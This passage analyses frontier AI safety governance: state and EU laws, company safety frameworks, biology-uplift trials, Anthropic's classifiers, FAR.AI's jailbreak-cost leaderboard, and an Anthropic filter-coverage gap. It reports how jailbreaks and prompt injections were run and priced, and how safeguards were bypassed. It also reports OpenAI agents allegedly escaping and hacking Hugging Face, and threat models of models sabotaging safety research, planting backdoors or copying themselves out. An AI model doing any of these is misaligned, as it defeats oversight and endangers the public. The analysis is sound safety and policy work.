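Google's policy commits it to running new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project then asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

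A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

The Midas Project infers from this sequence that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, and that for seven days users had access to an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing and the size of the jump make this plausible but don't prove it. The 31.1% score belongs to Gemini 3 Pro, not the earlier version of Deep Think, so the jump could reflect a new model, the Deep Think mode, or both. Deep Think gives a model more computing time on each problem, which can raise scores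 considerably even when the underlying model is the same.

Which model it was may matter less than the two sides assume, because the rule, as Gallagher quotes it, applies to any update that materially increases performance, whichever model it runs on. Google could answer that a gain on abstract puzzles is little evidence of a gain in weapons or hacking ability, and so was not material to the risks in its policy. That may be right, but the rule leaves that judgement to Google. The quoted rule also requires evaluation but doesn't mention publication, so Google kept it if the additional tests covered the relevant dangers and Google finished them before 12 February. The spokesperson's quoted words don't include the subject, date or results of those tests, and without them an outsider can't establish whether Google complied.

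### Numbers and words

xAI's limit made a breach easy to see. Anyone could compare one line in the policy with one line in the model card, and xAI had published both. A verbal rule rarely allows this. Even Johnston, who thought that a plain reading of OpenAI's framework put the models behind the July hack at the Critical level, accepted that its wording left room for dispute. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models used were severe enough to qualify.

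But a numerical limit constrains a company only if the company also specifies how and where it applies. xAI did not specify whether its rule covered coding models, or whether every mode of a model had to pass. The same policy also required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but xAI didn't specify whether these included attempts to trick the system. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions asked plainly and 20% of those with a prompt injection, which is text written to override a system's instructions. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through, but xAI could be comfortably within its limit or well over it depending on whether the test included prompt injections.

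Rules expressed in words can cover dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as long-range autonomy. But somebody has to interpret the words, and in OpenAI's and Google's cases, the company with a product to release did so. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model is released.

The companies that disclosed more were easier to criticise. The strongest evidence against xAI and OpenAI comes from their own model cards, where xAI published its failing scores and OpenAI admitted that it lacked a good test. Google disclosed less about the Deep Think update, and the complaint against it is the hardest to prove. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules and publish fewer results. xAI did make its rule vaguer when it dropped the MASK limit, although it still publishes a MASK score.

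## Laws that require companies to publish and follow safety policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes it illegal for a large AI company to break its own safety policy. xAI had violated only its own policy when it released a model that failed the company's honesty limit in August 2025. The law was in force by February 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of ignoring its safety framework. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The European Union has stricter rules. The laws differ most in how much evidence officials can obtain.

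### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety policy for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. With each new frontier model, the companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put these summaries in a system card.

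The policy must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so each company decides how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold, which tests to run and how well a safeguard has to work. The company must describe its approach to outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

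Officials receive slightly more information than the public. About every three months, large companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act gives officials no specific right to demand that version. It protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Such reports may be the most likely way for hidden evidence to become known.

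Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the Act, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, one maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The protected employees can also sue, but only over retaliation.

The law may also not cover many of the models it was written for. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. SB 53 doesn't require a risk summary for a model below that threshold, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update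 the definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same computing threshold as SB 53 and covers the same ten topics, but a company must describe "in detail" how it handles them. The main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider requiring further reports, including information after an incident, so New York could eventually obtain more evidence than California does.

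An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required more evidence from the start. Developers had to make unredacted policies available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, and hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she negotiated removed both duties. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law is still vague about what makes a safety policy good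 enough, and it requires less proof that a company has followed one.

CSIS reports that California legislators similarly added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, SB 315.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also apply them to smaller models it considers dangerous enough. Companies must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. By contrast, SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe what they do and then keep to that description.

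The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. They also give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety policies and to a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can ask any provider for further documents and evaluate a model itself.

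| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Strictest duties over 10^25 operations, or by designation |
| Standard for the policy | The company's own | The company's own, described "in detail" | Duties in the Act, with methods in the Code |
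| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Officials' access to full evidence | No specific right | No specific right, but the new office can make rules | Signatories provide it, and the Commission can demand more |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

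No federal law in the United States requires companies to prove their safety claims. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it. If passed as drafted, the bill could free companies from some of their duties under those state laws.

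### An attack below the reporting threshold

California's reporting rule failed an early test when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's models were being tested for hacking ability rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied. The Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear whether any of the state laws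 required a report. The EU's Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It later asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web). State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that he thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

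Attorney General Rob Bonta used older powers instead. He opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

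A court hasn't decided whether this is true. If the case goes ahead, Bonta may obtain internal records that SB 53 would not have given him, but only after an attack and a lawsuit. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, so even the subpoena may not have produced everything he wanted.

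### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She sees this as a way to minimize Anthropic's legal obligations.

Anthropic gave a different account when it published the framework in December 2025, saying that the document explained how it assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It said its voluntary policy would continue to set out what it considers best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. One reasonable argument for keeping the two separate is that a company would have a reason to stop setting ambitious goals if every one became a legal duty.

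The division affects what an official can enforce. Suppose Anthropic published a risk report nine months after its last one, although its voluntary policy requires one at least every six months. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic has designated the compliance document as that framework. Unless that document sets the same deadline, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the voluntary policy also counts. He could argue that it does because the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

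He would have a stronger case if a company made a false statement. SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or its management in any document. If Anthropic wrote in a risk report that a classifier checked all the traffic on a product, knowing that it didn't, it couldn't defend itself by saying that the report was voluntary. But a promise to meet a deadline isn't a false statement if the company meant to keep it when it made it, even if it then misses the deadline.

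Even a legally binding promise can be temporary. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been in the compliance framework, the company could still have removed it in February 2026. It would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but wouldn't have needed anyone's permission.

### Who should write the standards?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has said that SB 53's openness about which methods companies use is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Ball also advised on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It supports letting companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims.

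SB 53 partly supports Ball's view. Its most precise technical rule is the computing threshold, which already excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Tests can become outdated just as quickly. If a legislator had copied xAI's limit on lying into law in 2025, the law would have relied on a test whose grading xAI changed within a year.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but she objects that companies now write the rules by which others judge them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would therefore probably pass it. xAI's record also gives her some support, because the company dropped its numerical limit about five months after SB 53 made breaking that limit illegal, although there is no evidence that the law caused the change.

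She points to accounting, where an independent expert body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI. Governments would define the outcomes they want, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such system exists yet, and it would need experts who understand the models but don't depend on the companies that make them.

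Ball's argument about methods is persuasive, but it doesn't justify withholding results. An official can ask for a company's complete test records without telling it which tests to run. The earlier RAISE Act combined audits and unredacted policies with freedom over methods, which shows that legislators can require proof and still allow flexibility. A government office holding details of weapons tests would attract thieves and need staff able to interpret the results. These are reasons to restrict who sees the evidence and to hire experts. Without access to the evidence, officials can't do the verification that *Trust but Verify* assigns to them, and the report says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

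### What a company can keep to itself

SB 53 makes previously voluntary promises legally binding and makes summaries of risk assessments routine. However, a company can comply fully and still have weak evidence. It might test a safeguard with 50 simple attacks, find no failures and accurately summarise the result. The law doesn't require it to publish the attacks, say how skilled the testers were or reveal how much traffic bypasses the safeguard. If the company then wrongly claims that the risk is low, it has a defence as long as the claim was reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

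The Attorney General could argue that relying on 50 simple attacks was unreasonable, but he would first have to learn how the company ran the test, and a summary may not include those details. In Europe, the AI Office can ask for them before anything goes wrong. The public and independent researchers have no such right under either system, so they depend on what the company chooses to release.

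## Safeguards against help with biological weapons

Outsiders have more evidence about AI and biological weapons than the summaries that SB 53 requires. Researchers have tested novices in a laboratory with and without AI, and red-teamers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filters.

A company that calls its model safe with respect to biological weapons is making claims about how much closer the model brings someone to making a weapon, how hard it is to get past the safeguards, and whether the safeguards run on everything people send to the model. Weak safeguards would hardly matter if the model gave almost no help, but if it gives a lot, the company needs safeguards that are hard to defeat and always on.

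### Novices in the laboratory

AI models now beat many specialists on written biology tests, but a beginner with a model's help can still fail at the laboratory work. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift", and the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. They recruit people with little experience, randomly assign them to two groups and give both groups the same tasks. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may also use AI models. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and motivated, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

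*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It followed 153 people for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which could have blocked answers and hidden what the models could do.

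The participants had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

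The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, on cells, DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure but was too small to rule out a considerable one.

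The trial's designers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer succeeded, even though the researchers lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold before they learned who was in which group. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results tend to favor the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range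 from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is not very concerned by an improvement of around 1.4-fold, and worries more about a speed-up of ten times or more, or about people doing things they previously could not. The trial gives some reassurance about a tenfold effect on novices. It gives less reassurance about people doing things that were previously beyond them, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

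The trial may also understate how much AI can help a determined person. Participants had four hours of training in using the models and could not consult them outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. In *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, GovAI says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect. It also wants researchers to start designing trials with expert participants, who may be able to do more with the same advice.

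The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added only for the last two weeks. Companies have since replaced all of these several times. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, where a 2026 model recommends the right ones.

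This changes the meaning of the trial's result. If many participants failed because the advice was wrong, part of the obstacle has already gone. Better models would make little difference under another natural explanation, that text can't teach hands-on skills. Only another trial could settle whether better advice would have helped more participants finish.

For now, the evidence from tasks done on a computer conflicts with the evidence from laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. For hands-on work, the review still relies on the 2025 trial. GovAI recommends a new trial about every six months and says the main barrier is finding skilled people to run them, not the cost. It also concedes that rigorous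 trials don't fit companies' release schedules, so a company will usually have to decide about a new model using results from an older one.

Anthropic no longer relies on its models being unable to help attackers, so it depends heavily on its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's August risk report says that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers. The models remain below Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, but the company has changed that threshold from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording reasonably describes the main danger, but worries that it leaves out others.

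### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic's main safeguard here is a set of classifiers, which the company described in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. Under it, an explanation of how vaccines work would be allowed, and instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would be blocked. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and rewrites them in other languages and styles. The company trains the classifiers on these examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway through.

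This method makes the safeguard fairly easy to change. If the classifiers block too much or miss a new kind of request, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without altering the main model.

Anthropic offered outsiders cash rewards to attack an early version of its classifiers. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a list of forbidden questions. None of them found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter one and tested it mainly with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the lighter classifiers. The lighter version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to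 run the model by 23.7%.

These figures describe different versions of the filter, so they don't show that a version that used little compute and rarely refused harmless requests went unbroken for 3,000 hours. When Anthropic opened a public challenge in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The grading also limits what the 2025 results can show. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, and checked whether the answer gave concrete steps. This is a sensible way to detect leaked information, but it does not establish whether the information was correct or would have helped anyone in a laboratory.

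Anthropic has since redesigned the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, since an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. To save computing, the production version works in two stages. A simple program examines signals inside the main model as it works, and a second check, which uses more computing, runs only when something looks suspicious. The researchers compare versions by the number of serious weaknesses that testers find per thousand queries. They count only testers who triggered the classifiers on more than 5% of their queries, because other users' harmless conversations would make the system look stronger than it is.

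A model can have a low average rate of false refusals and still refuse many legitimate requests from one group of users. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions. Across all of the company's tests, the same change in scoring lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

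Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company asked experts to comment on a revised constitution, and the new classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests. The company also says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful ones. The retraining was probably worthwhile, since a filter that refuses many ordinary questions gives scientists a reason to use a model with weaker protection. But any earlier measurement of the classifier's strength applies to the old version.

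### The price of breaking four models

Companies usually compare a new safeguard with their own previous one, which doesn't show how it ranks against a competitor's. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against the leading models of four companies and estimated what it would cost an attacker to defeat each model's safeguards reliably (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

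The researchers began with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests, reviewed by outside specialists, for information with little or no legitimate use. The other half were openly malicious. For chemistry and explosives, the researchers also tested the models without trying to bypass their safeguards, and every model refused almost every request.

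The team then built 1,500 attacks from widely available techniques. A program put together 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team first tried each attack on eight requests from one area. If it drew harmful answers to at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

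To turn these results into a price, the researchers imagined an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time, gives each a quick check, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first that works reliably:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack

They also adjusted for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea exploit the same weakness. The price covers the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

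The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated cost of finding one was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The expert's 500 attacks did far better, with 385 and 231 successes. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The costs by area were as follows:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
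|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Single areas can cost more than the overall figure because the overall figure counts a success in any of them.

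All four models have the same entry in the biology column, which matters most here. Grok and Gemini failed cheaply only in the other four areas. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), obscures this by saying that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". It also gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks, while the technical report gives $206. The technical report's figures are the better guide because it shows its calculations. The report also shows that the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5.

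But the biology results are also the least reliable in the study. An AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the successes of every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would appear to work on only 48, or 67%, short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The true effect was probably smaller, because the estimate rests on 60 examples and the misses may cluster in certain kinds of answer. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is weak evidence that their safeguards in this area are strong.

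The results for Claude and GPT look more reliable. Reviewers checked 100 responses each from two earlier models in these families, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second look found no successful jailbreaks, so the grader had missed none in that sample. Claude and GPT ran at a lower reasoning setting than the other models in the first round, but FAR.AI says that lower settings generally make a model easier to break, so this probably didn't make their results look better.

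### What it means that two models held

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by the rule of three, and FAR.AI converted that rate into a cost. The figure is the same wherever no attack worked, including for Grok in biology, so it reflects the amount of testing. A safeguard that would cost $15,000 to break would get the same entry as one that would cost $15 million.

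"Held" therefore means that someone with FAR.AI's tools, its kinds of attack and less than about $14,000 would probably fail. Safeguards that strong would stop many people acting alone, but the result is much weaker evidence that they would stop a well-funded group or attackers with other methods. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

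Other evidence confirms that skilled people can do better. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Access returned on 1 July with that weakness fixed, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Mowshowitz also concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible.

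FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed kinds of attack reliably works against a model in any of the five areas. Developers can meet it with defences that other companies already use, such as filters on requests and answers combined with monitoring of the model's reasoning. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard. Timm and colleagues say that meeting it does not make a model secure.

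FAR.AI's standard sets a low bar, but outsiders can test whether a company meets it, which is rarely true of the rules that companies write for themselves. xAI's limits on answers to restricted biology questions did not specify whether they covered attempts to trick the model. FAR.AI's standard covers only such attempts, and its 75% threshold is public. The standard could become less useful if companies trained their safeguards against the listed attacks and left similar ones unaddressed, although FAR.AI plans to keep revising it.

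The comparison is also relevant to the argument about competitors that Anthropic made when it dropped its promise to pause. If an attacker can get equally useful help from a second model after the first refuses, even good safeguards at the first company mainly delay the attacker. This supports a minimum standard for all companies, but it doesn't justify weaker safeguards at the best-protected ones, because they often have the most capable models.

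### Eleven months without the classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic began protecting its most capable models with the classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published that month, argued that the company's protections met its own standard for dangerous models. From that month until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give Anthropic feedback by talking to its models and rating the answers.

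Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of 14 August 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It adds that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

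The cause was that traffic from the platforms carried a flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off blocking. The flag also turned off the classifiers' records, so nothing from these conversations reached the people or programs that review suspicious use. If the classifiers had kept recording, even without blocking, a reviewer might have noticed that dangerous requests were being answered. Without those records, the only way to find them was to go back to the raw transcripts.

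The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap. In the month the gap closed, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

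To find out whether anyone had misused the larger gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

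That conclusion is plausible, since very few people want to make a biological weapon and fewer still would seek access through a data-labelling job. But the review could have missed an attacker. Anthropic says one might have got in as a red-teamer, and their questions would then have looked like part of the job. Staff read only a small share of the red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 they read came from the 378 that the model had flagged, and they found nothing, up to about one in ten of the 378, or roughly three dozen, could still be a problem. The review's reliability also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation.

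Anthropic also corrected its earlier safety judgement. In its February 2026 risk report, it had rated the risk as very low while the gap was open, and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now says the risk at that time was low rather than very low. As Karnofsky observed, publishing reports may make staff more careful about changing the classifiers, but they can only be careful about changes they know of.

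### Why testing the classifiers could not reveal the gap

Suppose that a share *c* of harmful requests passes through a classifier, that a share *f* of those gets past it, and that the model would answer a share *u* of harmful requests with no classifier running. The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

*c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

Red-teamers who test a classifier send all their attacks through it, so *c* is 1 and the test measures *f*. They would learn more about *f* from another 3,000 hours of testing, but nothing about *c*.

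In the 2025 figures, 4.4% of the automated attacks succeeded when Anthropic's classifier had full coverage. A perfect classifier would have done hardly any better if one harmful request in twenty had bypassed it. Since 86% of attacks succeeded without a classifier, 5% × 86%, or 4.3%, would have succeeded. Even this understates the risk from incomplete coverage, because an attacker who discovers the unprotected route will use it every time.

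FAR.AI's method would also have missed the gap, because its researchers reached the models through the companies' ordinary developer interfaces. Similarly, if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think it quite likely that they had bypassed them rather than defeated them.

Checking that classifiers cover all of a company's model traffic is mostly record-keeping. The company can count the exchanges its models handled in a week and the exchanges its classifiers checked, and explain any difference. It can also send a test request that the classifiers ought to block through every route into the model, including those used by contractors and staff. Both checks take little effort compared with thousands of hours of red-teaming. They work only if someone has a complete list of the routes, and Anthropic's February report shows that the company's list omitted the feedback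 platforms.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. The company says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps in their own systems. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the others have better coverage or haven't checked.

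## Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which disclosed the gap in the company's biology classifiers, also argues in more than 60 pages that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument is in effect a safety case built on eight claims.

Anthropic's argument covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, especially Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which the company considers slightly more capable. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Internal use matters because a misaligned model inside an AI company could interfere with the code, data and safety tests for the next model.

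Anthropic examines eight ways a model could cause harm. It could quietly put less effort into safety research, or sabotage it. It could plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. When used outside Anthropic, it could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

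The argument excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm and neglects harm that a model causes while pursuing some other goal. He thinks most of the damage in the events around OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was of the second kind. If so, Anthropic could still have a serious accident even if it is right about all eight routes.

### How the argument divides the risk

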